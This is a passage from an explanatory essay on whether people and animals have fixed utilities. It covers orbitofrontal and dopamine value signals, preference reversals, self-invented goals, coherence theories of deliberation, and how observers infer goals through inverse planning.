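The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The monkeys saw a cue for an even gamble between 0.1 and 0.4 ml, 0.5 and 0.8 ml, or 0.9 and 1.2 ml, and then received one of the two amounts without making a choice. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml more than the gamble's average, but the cells responded about twice as strongly to it in the middle gamble, where the utility curve was steepest. The response therefore seems to reflect the difference in utility rather than in millilitres. When the monkeys received the smaller amount,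 the cells as a group showed no such pattern, perhaps because they fire so slowly at rest that their firing rate has little room to fall.

This is probably the closest match between a brain signal and a utility function in the theory's own sense. It doesn't show that the monkeys weight probabilities linearly, because nearly all the gambles, including the twelve new ones, had even odds. If a monkey gave a 50 percent chance a weight of 0.42, as Tversky and Kahneman's formula does for people, the utility of 0.76 ml would be 0.42 instead of 0.5. A separate measurement used other probabilities, but only for amounts up to half a millilitre.

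### Are the signals values?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the brain can work out values when it has to, but they doubt that it usually chooses this way. They use "value" to mean a number on a single scale that an option has regardless of the alternatives.

One objection to the claim that brain cells encode value is that anything that influences choice will correlate with value. A monkey pays more attention to a better juice, gets more excited and moves toward it faster. Cells may also just represent the identity of each option. Experiments often use only a few options, so by chance some of these cells will fire most for the best option and least for the worst, while others do the reverse. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some cells fire more as value rises and some fire less, but most show no relation to value.

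The stimulation results answer much of this objection, because an effect that reverses with the range of amounts is difficult to attribute to excitement or to the identity of a juice. But the researchers still had to assume that more firing means more value. Hayden and Niv propose a more direct test of the scale. If the cells represent value, they should respond to a new combination of two 0.05 ml offers the same way they respond to a single 0.10 ml offer. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this test.

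They also argue that many of the signals are relative. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. In later experiments that showed options one at a time, activity during the second option tracked the difference between the two. Such a signal already contains the result of a comparison, so it can't be what the brain compares.

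Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think that adjustment to the range of offers explains Tremblay and Schultz's result. Full adjustment seems to take at least ten to twenty trials. When the alternative changes unpredictably from trial to trial, the cells don't have time to adjust fully, so their response to a given juice can stay the same. When the same two rewards appear together for a whole block, the cells adjust to that pair, and their responses look like a ranking of the two.

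This explanation means that the same firing rate stands for four drops in one session and ten in another. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), this adjustment would bias choices arbitrarily if nothing corrected for it, yet monkeys' preferences stay the same when the range changes. Some later stage must therefore put the values back on a common scale. If so, that scale is a property of the whole circuit, and a drink's value can't be read from one cell's firing rate alone.

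### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv also describe ways of choosing that need no values. One is the priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter and colleagues proposed in 2006. For choices between possible gains, it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the option with the better smallest prize.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest prize. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the option with the lower chance.
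3. Otherwise, take the option with the largest prize.

In Allais's first pair, the smallest prize is $1 million for A and nothing for B. The gap is more than a tenth of $5 million, so a person following the heuristic picks A at the first step. In the second pair, the smallest prize is nothing for both C and D. The chances of getting nothing are 89 and 90 percent, which are too close to decide the choice, so the person goes to the third step and picks D for its $5 million. Choosing A and D is the common pattern, and the heuristic produces it without multiplying a prize by a probability or giving an option a total value.

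Hayden and Niv add that when people can choose what information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next. Someone working out a total for each option would more naturally finish one option before starting another. Peterson and colleagues found that the worth of a prize seems to depend on the prizes in the competing gamble, which also fits attribute-by-attribute comparison.

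But the heuristic can't fully explain people's choices. It would also pick a sure $11 over a 99 percent chance of $100, because the smallest prizes differ by more than $10, and hardly anyone would choose that. To use the heuristic sensibly, a person must notice when one option is far better overall, which seems to take at least a rough sense of value.

The brain could also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In the actor-critic model, one part of the system, the critic, predicts how much reward a situation will bring. The other part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than predicted and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Suppose four actions yield one, two, three and three drops of juice. The actor may end up always taking the third action, so that its probabilities of choosing the four are 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then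 chooses as well as possible, but those probabilities don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn an option's value relative to its alternatives. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. They later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing option. They tended to choose the losing option, which they had got used to preferring. Someone who had learned all the options' values on one scale would not have done so.

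But this kind of learning still needs a common scale. To compare a reward with a prediction, the critic has to measure juice, effort and delay in the same units, and Hayden and Niv acknowledge that models of reinforcement learning assume a common currency for reward. The dopamine results fit this well, because the cells Stauffer and colleagues recorded respond to the difference between reward and prediction. So the brain could use one scale for learning even if it often makes choices without it.

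### Separating value from preference

In *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, Shi (2021) notes that the usual definition of value is circular, since researchers infer values from the choices that values are meant to explain. He suggests that finding the neurons that encode value could remove the circularity. Hayden and Niv reply that researchers identify those neurons by how well their activity matches choices. To show that a cell tracks value and not simply preference, researchers would need a case in which the two differ.

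Shi's experiments may show that offer value cells don't merely mirror preference. He mixed trials in which monkeys saw two juices together with trials in which they saw them one after the other. The monkeys favoured their preferred juice more strongly when the juices came in sequence, but Shi found no matching change in how the offer value cells responded, and the bias appeared only late in the trial.

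On the other side, Hayden and Niv cite research in which activity in the region changed after training altered people's preferences but not the items' economic value. Defenders of value cells can say that the training made the items subjectively more valuable. That may be true, but they would need to say beforehand which changes in preference count as changes in value.

### A map of the task

If choices depend on values in the orbitofrontal cortex, switching the region off should disrupt those choices. Studies of rodents have produced conflicting results. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), who had switched off the outer part of the region in earlier work, switched off the middle part in rats, and the rats chose between foods as before. Switching it off made the same rats worse at another task, which suggests that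 the method worked. Reviewers of the paper were less sure, because the light-sensitive protein that the method relies on had had less time to build up before the choice test than before the other task.

Other laboratories got the opposite result. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper brain structure, to make economic decisions. Ballesta and colleagues report that mice fell back on simple habits when the orbitofrontal cortex was switched off, such as repeating their last choice or always licking on the same side.

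Geoffrey Schoenbaum led the work that found no effect in rats. In 2014, he, Niv and others had already proposed that the region instead keeps track of where the animal is in a task, especially when the animal can't see this directly. In terms of a Markov decision process, the region would identify the current state, and other parts of the brain could attach values to it or learn what to do there.

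Padoa-Schioppa and Cai discuss an experiment that can be used to compare the two views. Monkeys had to look at one of two targets, following a signal that meant either "same as last time" or "the other one". At the end of each trial, the activity of cells in the region depended on which target the monkey had just picked. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai interpret this activity as representing the identity of the chosen option, like the chosen juice signal. A map of the task would also predict it, because the monkey must remember which target it picked in order to follow the next signal.

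The 2020 stimulation experiment is harder to explain on the map view, since it isn't obvious why disturbing a map would make a monkey favour whichever juice has the wider range of values. But the views can be combined, because an animal has to know what it is being offered before it can value it. Combining them could also explain why rats sometimes manage without the region, because they may need neither a map nor a new valuation to make a familiar choice between two visible foods.

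### From drinks to careers

Padoa-Schioppa told the university's news service that the circuit involved in choosing between juices probably also serves major decisions, such as which career to choose or whom to marry (Bhandari, 2020, *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*).

Some evidence from people supports a modest version of this. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review brain-imaging studies that found value signals in or near the same region when people traded money against food, risk or delay. Studies also found them when people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of a rescue in hypothetical cases. People with damage to the region are more likely than others to prefer one food to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. However, the imaging often shows the signals nearer the middle of the brain than the cells found in monkeys, and nobody is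 sure why.

A career choice differs from these tasks in ways that matter to the mechanism. The monkeys had tasted the drinks, chose hundreds of times a session and got their juice almost immediately. Stauffer and colleagues gave their monkeys more than 10,000 trials with each gamble. Someone deciding whether to become a doctor may make that choice only once, without having experienced the outcome or seen a series of similar offers that her neurons could adjust to.

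The value of a career also differs in kind from the value of a drink of juice. Hayden and Niv distinguish the value of a single reward from the expected sum of all the rewards that follow a choice. The juice experiments concern single rewards, whereas a planner who solves the Bellman equation chooses by the sum. Even if monkeys value drinks on a perfect scale, it doesn't follow that people can add up the salary, friendships and night shifts of a thirty-year career.

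People may not need to put options on a common scale of value to choose between them. Hayden and Niv point out that nobody has to calculate anything to choose between an orange and a car, because a thirsty person needs the orange and a person with somewhere to go needs the car. Someone who wants to treat patients may rule out most careers in the same way, without deciding how much medicine is worth compared with music. She might need a common scale only later, when two hospitals offer her jobs and one pays more but has a longer commute. Even then she may use it badly. Hayden and Niv observe that people will spend more time choosing a brand of tinned tuna than the possible savings justify.

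## Goals people invent and preferences they construct

A doctor choosing between two hospitals can ask how much extra salary would make up for a longer commute. If she has fixed utilities, the fifth feature, her answer should not depend on how the question is asked, because it comes from values she already has. Experiments since about 1970 suggest that people often work out such values only when asked, and that different questions lead them to different values. People also invent goals they didn't have an hour earlier, such as catching a ball off a bedroom wall.

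### Preferring one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

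The students first picked the bet in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price they would sell each one for. Someone with fixed utilities who would rather play the P bet should also ask more for it.

The students picked the P bet about half the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they asked a higher price for the $ bet. When they picked the $ bet, they asked more for the P bet only 6 percent of the time. They rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't indifferent between the bets. Random errors at a constant rate in each task couldn't produce such a lopsided pattern either.

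Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting with the prize and adjusting it downward. The P bet needs almost no adjustment, but the $ bet needs a large one, and people don't adjust enough. On average, students priced the $ bets $3.56 above their average payoff and the P bets 7 cents below. When choosing, people have no such starting point and can compare the bets directly. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the amounts people could lose affected choices but not prices, while the amounts they could win affected prices but not choices.

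Reversals also occurred when people played for real money. In a third experiment, 11 of 14 students reversed at least once after careful training. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

### Which answer is the real one?

These results alone don't rule out fixed utilities. Perhaps the students' choices expressed what they wanted, and they made a mistake when setting prices. If so, they should want to correct the prices once they see the conflict. Of the 11 students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing how someone could take their points, and two refused.

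Lichtenstein and Slovic give a transcript of an interview with one of the two students. He had priced a $ bet at 550 points and a P bet at 400, but had chosen the P bet all three times. The experimenter proposed to sell him the $ bet for 550 points, swap it for the P bet he preferred, and buy that back for 401. He would then own neither bet and be 149 points poorer. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to someone but together leave them worse off for certain. The 550 points was the price at which he would sell the $ bet, and people usually pay less to buy a bet than they would accept for it, but he agreed that the first trade was reasonable.

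The student laughed and admitted that his answers were inconsistent, but he didn't know which one to give up. He wouldn't lower the 550 to 399 "just to make myself look rational", because he didn't think the bet was worth so little. He also wouldn't choose the $ bet, because he would be happier playing the other.

People also reverse their preferences when no gambling is involved. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment by Fischer and colleagues with two job offers. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday, and job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. Most students chose B. Later they had to say what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday exactly as good as A. Most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies they preferred A to B.

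Neither answer is clearly the mistake here, since neither question requires calculating with probabilities. Many psychologists conclude that people construct preferences when they need them, based on whatever the question makes prominent. The student asked to name a salary may think mainly about making up for ten lost days of holiday, while the student asked to choose may think mainly about the extra $5,000.

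People don't construct all their preferences, however. Participants in these experiments already knew that they preferred more money to less. The evidence better fits a moderate version of the claim, that people have settled some comparisons in advance but not the rates at which they would trade one good for another, and expected utility theory needs those rates.

### Asking people to invent a game

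In the betting experiments, the researchers supplied the options and asked people to value them. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) let people make up their own goals. Participants explored a virtual child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, then described a single-player game with scoring rules. They could try the game and revise it. The study yielded 98 usable games.

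In one game, players threw a ball against a wall and got a point each time they caught or touched it on the rebound. In another, they stacked five differently shaped blocks in a fixed order for ten points. Many participants reused the same few ideas. The five most common rule components made up 47.5 percent of all uses, but half of the 126 components appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects, as nobody proposed stacking balls, though some proposed throwing blocks.

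Davidson and colleagues translated each game into a short program that takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. In simplified form, the program for the wall game is:

score = number of times (player throws ball → ball touches wall → player catches or touches ball)

The order of events matters. A player who catches the rebound ends up holding the ball, just as she did before throwing it, so a reward that depended only on the final state of the room would be the same for a successful throw as for no throw at all.

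The researchers then built a model that invents games. It scores a game g as

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) is a list of 89 features, such as the game's length and whether its parts are related, and θ is a list of weights. To set the weights, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing part of its program at random, and trained the model to score the original above the copies. The model then started from random programs and repeatedly altered them. It sorted the results into 2,000 categories by the kinds of throwing, stacking and so on that they involved, and kept the highest-scoring game in each.

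A hundred new participants rated human and computer-made games without knowing which were which. They rated computer-made games about the same as human games from the same category on all seven scales, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. They rated computer-made games from categories with no human games as less human-like and less fun to play. In one of these, players had to land golf balls in a bin but lost four points for every ball that landed there. The program defines a definite reward, but it is hard to imagine anyone adopting it as a goal.

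The study shows that programs can describe many playful goals, but not that people have such programs in their heads. Participants had to include a scoring system, and Davidson and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal like doing well in school. The score f(g) measures how much a game resembles the ones people made up, not the inventor's utility, and people found games with higher scores less creative.

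### Costs that children choose

Games often make a simple task harder. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) reports an experiment in which 38 children aged four and five fetched pencils or stickers. Only 18 percent did it in a needlessly difficult way when an adult asked for help, compared with 66 percent when the adult suggested making a game of it. Of the 19 children who fetched stickers as a game, 12 took a winding path, hopped or did something similar, including one who went round a spiral on the floor five times. None of the 19 who fetched stickers to help did anything of the kind.

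Of the 12 children who didn't go straight to the stickers, 11 followed the spiral, never straying from it by more than a footstep. Those who ignored a cup of pencils beside them and reached for pencils high on the wall reached straight up. Chu and Schulz conclude that the children changed their utility function and then acted efficiently according to the new one. If they are right, expected utility may describe how a child follows the spiral without explaining how she came to care about following it.

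Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, argue that even foolish or impossible goals can be valuable, because a person can test ideas against them and may come up with a plan that is useful for something else or that other people can adapt. Davidson and colleagues use an example from Chu's work, in which a man sets out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. He has to devise a way to record his progress, so the goal helps him think, whether or not he set it for that reason.

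### How a goal changes what counts as a reward

An adopted goal affects how people value outcomes along the way. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, review evidence that runners judge a marathon time against the time they were aiming for. In experiments, people learned from previously meaningless symbols once those symbols signalled success at a goal. People also tend to decide faster between good items than between poor ones when picking the best, but more slowly when picking the worst. Their speed therefore seems to depend on how well the items fit the current goal rather than on how much they like them.

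Expected utility theory can accommodate the runner by treating a four-hour finish as a different outcome depending on whether she aimed for four and a half hours or three and a half. But then she can't use her utilities to plan until she has chosen a target time, and choosing it changes how much each finishing time is worth to her.

It is also unclear how she should choose the aim. Suppose success is worth 100 to her whatever she aims for, and failure 0. She is certain to finish within six hours and has an even chance of finishing within four. Aiming for six hours has an expected utility of 100 and aiming for four has 50, so she should always pick the easier aim. Since many runners pick harder ones, they must value a goal for something besides the satisfaction of achieving it. Molinaro and Collins suggest treating the choice of a goal like any other value-based choice. They acknowledge that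 this can become circular, because goals also determine what people find valuable.

### Revising goals while deciding

The philosophers Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram proposed in the 1990s that people choose goals and actions together. On their theory of deliberative coherence, a person has a network of goals and possible actions. An action and the goals it helps to achieve support each other. Actions or goals that are hard to combine suppress each other. Some goals also have a priority of their own, such as those that reflect bodily needs. The person decides by adjusting the whole network until it settles, with some actions and goals accepted and others rejected.

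In one example, a decision theorist named Howard can't decide whether to accept a job at Harvard. A philosopher suggests that he calculate his expected utility, and Howard objects that the decision is too serious for that. To compare the two methods, suppose he gives excitement a priority of 1 and comfort a priority of 0.8. Moving would bring excitement, and staying would bring comfort.

If he maximises a given function, he proceeds as follows:

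1. He takes the values of excitement and comfort as settled.
2. He works out that moving is worth 1 and staying 0.8.
3. He moves. Comfort is still worth 0.8 to him.

On the coherence theory, he starts with the same priorities but also adjusts the goals. In a simplified version of the model, each goal or action settles at a level of

n/(1 + |n|)

where n is its own priority plus the levels of everything linked to it, each multiplied by the strength of the link. Let the link between an action and the goal it serves have a strength of 1, the link between moving and staying −2, and the link between excitement and comfort −0.5. If everything starts at 0 and changes gradually, the network settles at these levels:

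| | Before the job offer | After deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Comfort | 0.37 | −0.08 |
| Moving | – | 0.64 |
| Staying | – | −0.58 |

Howard also moves under this theory, but he now cares much less about comfort. Comfort gets 0.8 from its priority, but loses 0.58 through its link with the rejected option of staying and 0.31 through its conflict with excitement, so n is about −0.09 and comfort's level is −0.08. Howard's values change while he is still thinking, whereas becoming a parent may change someone's values through the experience itself.

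The theories make different predictions about what Howard does next. If he maximises a fixed function, he should pay as much for a quiet house near Harvard as he would have paid for the same quiet before the offer. If he has settled on a coherent plan, he should pay less. His initial leaning can also affect the decision. If he begins strongly inclined to stay, the same network settles with staying at 0.62 and moving at −0.52, whereas a maximiser would reach the same decision from either starting point.

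If Howard valued comfort less after the decision, that wouldn't be enough to confirm the theory, because he might just be justifying his choice. A better test would be to ask him to rate comfort several times while he is still undecided. If the theory is right, his ratings should start to fall before he decides, even if he learns nothing new about either job.

Thagard and Millgram also point out that people sometimes look for goals to suit what they already do. Someone who enjoys running every day may decide to enter a marathon, although she didn't start running to prepare for one. An academic torn between teaching and research may decide to serve both by writing a book based on a course. A defender of fixed utilities can answer that these people found a better way to get what they already wanted. That is plausible for the academic but less so for the runner, who may come to care about the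 marathon itself.

So far the theory is more a proposal than an established account. Its simulations of how people violate the axioms of expected utility were only rough, and the strengths of the links were chosen by hand. With enough freedom to choose them, a modeller could make Howard accept almost any plan.

### Is there a deeper utility?

Defenders of fixed utilities can accept that goals change and look for a fixed utility that explains which goals people adopt. Perhaps people adopt whichever goal promises the most learning, satisfies their curiosity best or adds most to their wellbeing. A person would then pick a goal g to maximise a fixed utility U and act to maximise the temporary reward r that comes with g. Davidson and colleagues mention curiosity and learning progress among the objectives that might guide which games people invent, though their model includes neither.

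Curiosity could explain why the runner doesn't aim to finish in six hours, since an easy goal would teach her little. But "curiosity" or "fun", like an unrestricted utility function, can fit any choice, including a child's fifth trip round the spiral.

To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the deeper quantity separately and predict the goal before the person picks it. Suppose they define learning progress as the rise in a child's success rate over her last twenty attempts. Her rate has risen from 30 to 50 percent at throwing balls into a bin, and from 90 to 92 percent at stacking blocks. If she picks games for learning progress, she should choose throwing. Once her throwing stops improving, she should lose interest in it, unless another measured benefit compensates. The same weights on learning, effort and fun should also predict her choices in a different room with different toys.

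An even better test would change learning progress directly. Researchers could secretly make the bin wider or narrower, so that one child keeps improving while another doesn't. If both kept throwing for equally long, learning progress would be a poor explanation. But people tend to persist with goals they have chosen, so the game each child chooses next would be a fairer measure.

Even a successful prediction might support only the as-if claim. *For a science of layered mechanisms* distinguishes real goals from "pseudo-goals" with the example of a heating system. An engineer may design the system to save fuel, but its thermostat only compares the room's temperature with a set temperature and doesn't represent fuel. The paper counts utility maximisation and even pleasure among the mind's pseudo-goals. Similarly, evolution might have made children enjoy inventing problems because this helps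 them learn, without any child choosing a game for how much they expect to learn from it.

A goal can also guide behaviour when the need that gave rise to it is absent. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives the example of going to a fancy restaurant. The goal is connected with hunger, but someone who isn't hungry may still spend an hour looking for the restaurant. Hunger may explain why people have such goals, but this person isn't planning how to become less hungry.

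### Coherence relative to a goal

If preferences depend on the question and the current goal, it may be unreasonable to expect a person's preferences to be coherent across her whole life. Kim argues that rationality does not require this. To have one coherent set of preferences for every possible decision, a person would have to consider every possible consequence, including owning a donkey that wears a blue hat. Nobody can do this, and Kim holds that people can't be obligated to do what they are unable to do.

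Considering only what is relevant doesn't solve the problem, because almost anything can be relevant. A choice about how to spend the weekend affects a person's family, her work and everyone she meets, and each of those effects has further effects. Kim therefore proposes that rationality, in its most basic form, requires coherence only within a single decision, relative to the goal a person has adopted for it. The goal determines which consequences matter and which are better. If Steve wants a cheap lunch today, he should rank restaurants by price, but he can rationally rank them differently tomorrow if he wants a quick one.

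Kim regards this as a minimal standard and builds on it a fuller one that allows for degrees of rationality. The minimal standard alone seems too lenient. Steve has different aims on different days, but the student with the two bets wanted points both when he chose between them and when he priced them. People were also able to make those answers more consistent, since nine of the 11 students interviewed changed at least one. People can't consider everything, but that doesn't excuse a conflict between two answers they have already given and can see side by side.

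Still, he could avoid losing his points without deciding what the $ bet was worth to him. He noticed immediately that the experimenter was ahead and asked how many times they would go through the trades. He only had to remember the first round and refuse the second to stop the pump.

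## Inferring people's goals from their actions

The student who chose one bet but priced the other higher gave the experimenter no clear answer about which he preferred. People face an easier version of this problem whenever they try to work out what someone wants from how they act. Research suggests that they assume others act roughly as expected utility theory describes, and many engineers build the same assumption into machines that learn what people want. The assumption can be useful even if it is false of the people being observed.

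### What infants expect

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy et al., 1995) tested whether babies expect others to act efficiently. The babies repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, the babies looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it moved in a straight line, even though only the jump was familiar. Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so these babies had apparently expected the circle to take the shortest route available.

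*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports the same result at nine months, and a similar one with shapes that showed no signs of being alive. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, babies of six to eight months looked longer when someone needlessly moved objects before reaching for a goal than when an arm bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm could.

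Expecting someone to act efficiently assumes much less about them than expecting them to maximize expected utility. Csibra and Gergely argue that a baby can predict the straight path from the goal and the obstacles alone, without supposing that the circle believes or wants anything. They compare two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road, "to get to the other side" and "it wanted to be on the other side". Only the second mentions a mental state. They think children later extend the first kind of explanation into the second, and can then make sense of people who act on false beliefs.

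### Rewards minus costs

Older children seem to attribute something closer to utilities. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose in *The naïve utility calculus* that, from an early age, people assume others choose whatever offers the largest expected reward minus cost. Their experiments tested whether children could infer one of these quantities from the other.

In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet had chosen each snack once, five-year-olds said it preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies, while a second liked them equally. Both took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, since only that puppet had given up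 something it wanted more.

Children also understand that people act on the rewards they expect, which may not be the ones they get. Four-year-olds saw two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber. One puppet then said "yuck", and the children judged that it had never seen the fruits before. Even two-year-olds considered effort when judging character. When two puppets refused to help a parent work a toy, the children thought the puppet that found the toy difficult was nicer than the one that could work it easily.

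An observer who subtracts effort from reward measures both on one scale, which is the fourth feature of expected utility. But Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say explicitly that their account describes people's intuitive theory of action, and that people may not act the way the theory describes. They compare the theory to intuitive physics, which oversimplifies how objects move but still helps people get around.

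### Running a planner backwards

Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions by assuming that it plans in some specified way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model the agent as solving a Markov decision process, and the observer as using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. The other term on the right needs a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is the noisy-choice rule:

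P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the expected value of taking action a and then continuing toward the goal, and β sets how reliably the agent takes the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action.

Suppose the traveller is crossing a station hall from S, and an observer wants to know whether she is going to the café (A) or the bookshop (B). She can move up, down, left or right, and each step lowers her utility by 1. The # squares are a wall.

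```
.  .  A
.  #  .
.  #  .
S  #  .
.  .  B
```

Her first step must be up or down. If she is going to the café, stepping up gives a route of 5 steps and stepping down a route of 7. If she is going to the bookshop, stepping up gives a route of 5 and stepping down a route of 3. She steps up. With β at 1, the probability of this is

e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.88 if she wants the café, and

e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.12 if she wants the bookshop.

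If the observer started with even odds, the probability that the café is the goal is now 0.88. If β were 2, it would be 0.98, because a more reliable planner is less likely to step the wrong way.

If the wall continues to the bottom of the hall, the shortest route to either shop starts by going up, and stepping down first would add two steps. The probability of stepping up is 0.88 for both goals, so the observer learns nothing from that step about which shop the traveller is heading to. She learns more from the same step when the gap is open, because the traveller could have used the gap.

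People reason this way too. In the first experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched 99 short animations of an agent crossing a maze toward one of three goals, and rated how likely each goal was. When the agent walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people rated the goal that required going around nearly twice as likely as the goal beyond the gap, even while the agent's latest steps fitted both goals equally well.

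The researchers compared several assumptions an observer might make about goals. In a second experiment, people saw the whole path first and then judged what the agent had been aiming for earlier. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's ratings:

| Assumption about the agent | Judged during the path | Judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
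| It may make one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule of thumb in the last row ignores most of the path, but it did almost as well as the best planning model. The two differed mainly where the agent's earlier steps mattered, and in those cases people's judgments agreed with the planning model's. In a third experiment, people saw an agent pass through the same spot on several journeys and predicted its next route. This time the model with stops on the way fitted best, at 0.96, against 0.54 for the model with changing goals. People evidently change their assumptions to suit the situation, so inverse planning is more a family of models than a single theory of how people understand each other.

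### Beliefs behind a wall

The maze models assume that the agent knows where everything is. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In one scene, a student leaves his office to buy lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building to see what is parked on the other side, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although none appeared.

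The modeled student has separate probabilities and utilities. He updates his beliefs when he sees something, loses a little utility with each step, and chooses by the noisy rule. Across 73 scenes, the model's inferences correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of what the student wanted and at 0.78 with their ratings of what he had believed. Neither a version in which he knew everything from the start nor one in which walking didn't reduce his utility could predict the belief ratings at all.

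A rule based only on the direction of movement predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77), but it did much worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, where people inferred the positions of food carts that only the agent could see, the full model reached 0.91 and the movement rule 0.61. These results are good evidence that people reason about what the agent sees and wants. But the researchers left out five scenes from the first experiment because the agent's behaviour didn't fit the assumption of rationality, so the results are less informative about how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense.

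### Attributing a structure and having it

The agents in these experiments were shapes on a screen whose paths the experimenters drew. Even a perfect correlation would therefore show only what observers assume about planning. Ho and Griffiths similarly treat expected utility as a false account of how people decide but a good account of how they interpret each other.

People could keep assuming that others maximise expected utility even if the assumption were badly wrong, because many kinds of planner act alike in ordinary cases. Someone who maximises expected utility walks straight to the café, and so does someone who goes there from habit or who stops planning at the first acceptable option. The mazes involved no gambles, so they can't show whether people expect others to weight probabilities linearly.

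People can also act in ways that make them easier to understand. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people only had to reach the goal, while others also had to show an observer which colours were safe. A learning program inferred the penalties better from the second group. How well an observer's theory works may therefore depend on whether the person she is watching wants her to understand.

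Observers also seem to attribute to people a commitment to their intentions that the standard theory leaves out. An observer who assumed that the players in the restaurant experiments maximised expected utility would have expected them to turn around after the drift, but most kept going. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention*, report two experiments in which people expected others to plan consistently with their intentions, even when they had conflicting desires.

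The 2009 maze models capture part of this, because they give the agent one goal at a time and let the observer assume that it rarely changes. In the first experiment, the best-fitting probability of a change after each step was 0.25. But this probability only describes how persistent goals are, not why someone would stick to a goal when an equally good one is closer. On this point, observers' expectations match people's behavior better than expected utility theory does.

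### Three readings of one taxi ride

Baker and colleagues' observers know how the agent plans and have to infer what it wants. In real life, people don't know either for certain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. There are always many. Suppose the traveller takes a taxi to the station:

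| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | To catch the train | Does whatever best achieves what she wants |
| Anti-rational | To miss the train | Does whatever worst achieves what she wants |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the same policy whatever she wants |

Someone who wanted to help her would call the taxi under the first interpretation and send it away under the second. Under the third, it wouldn't matter which they did.

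Watching her on other days doesn't help distinguish these readings. If most trains start leaving late and she switches to the bus, the rational reading predicts the switch because the bus is now the better way to catch the train, and the anti-rational reading predicts it because the bus is now the worse way to miss it. The indifferent planner produces the same switch because it contains her whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing.

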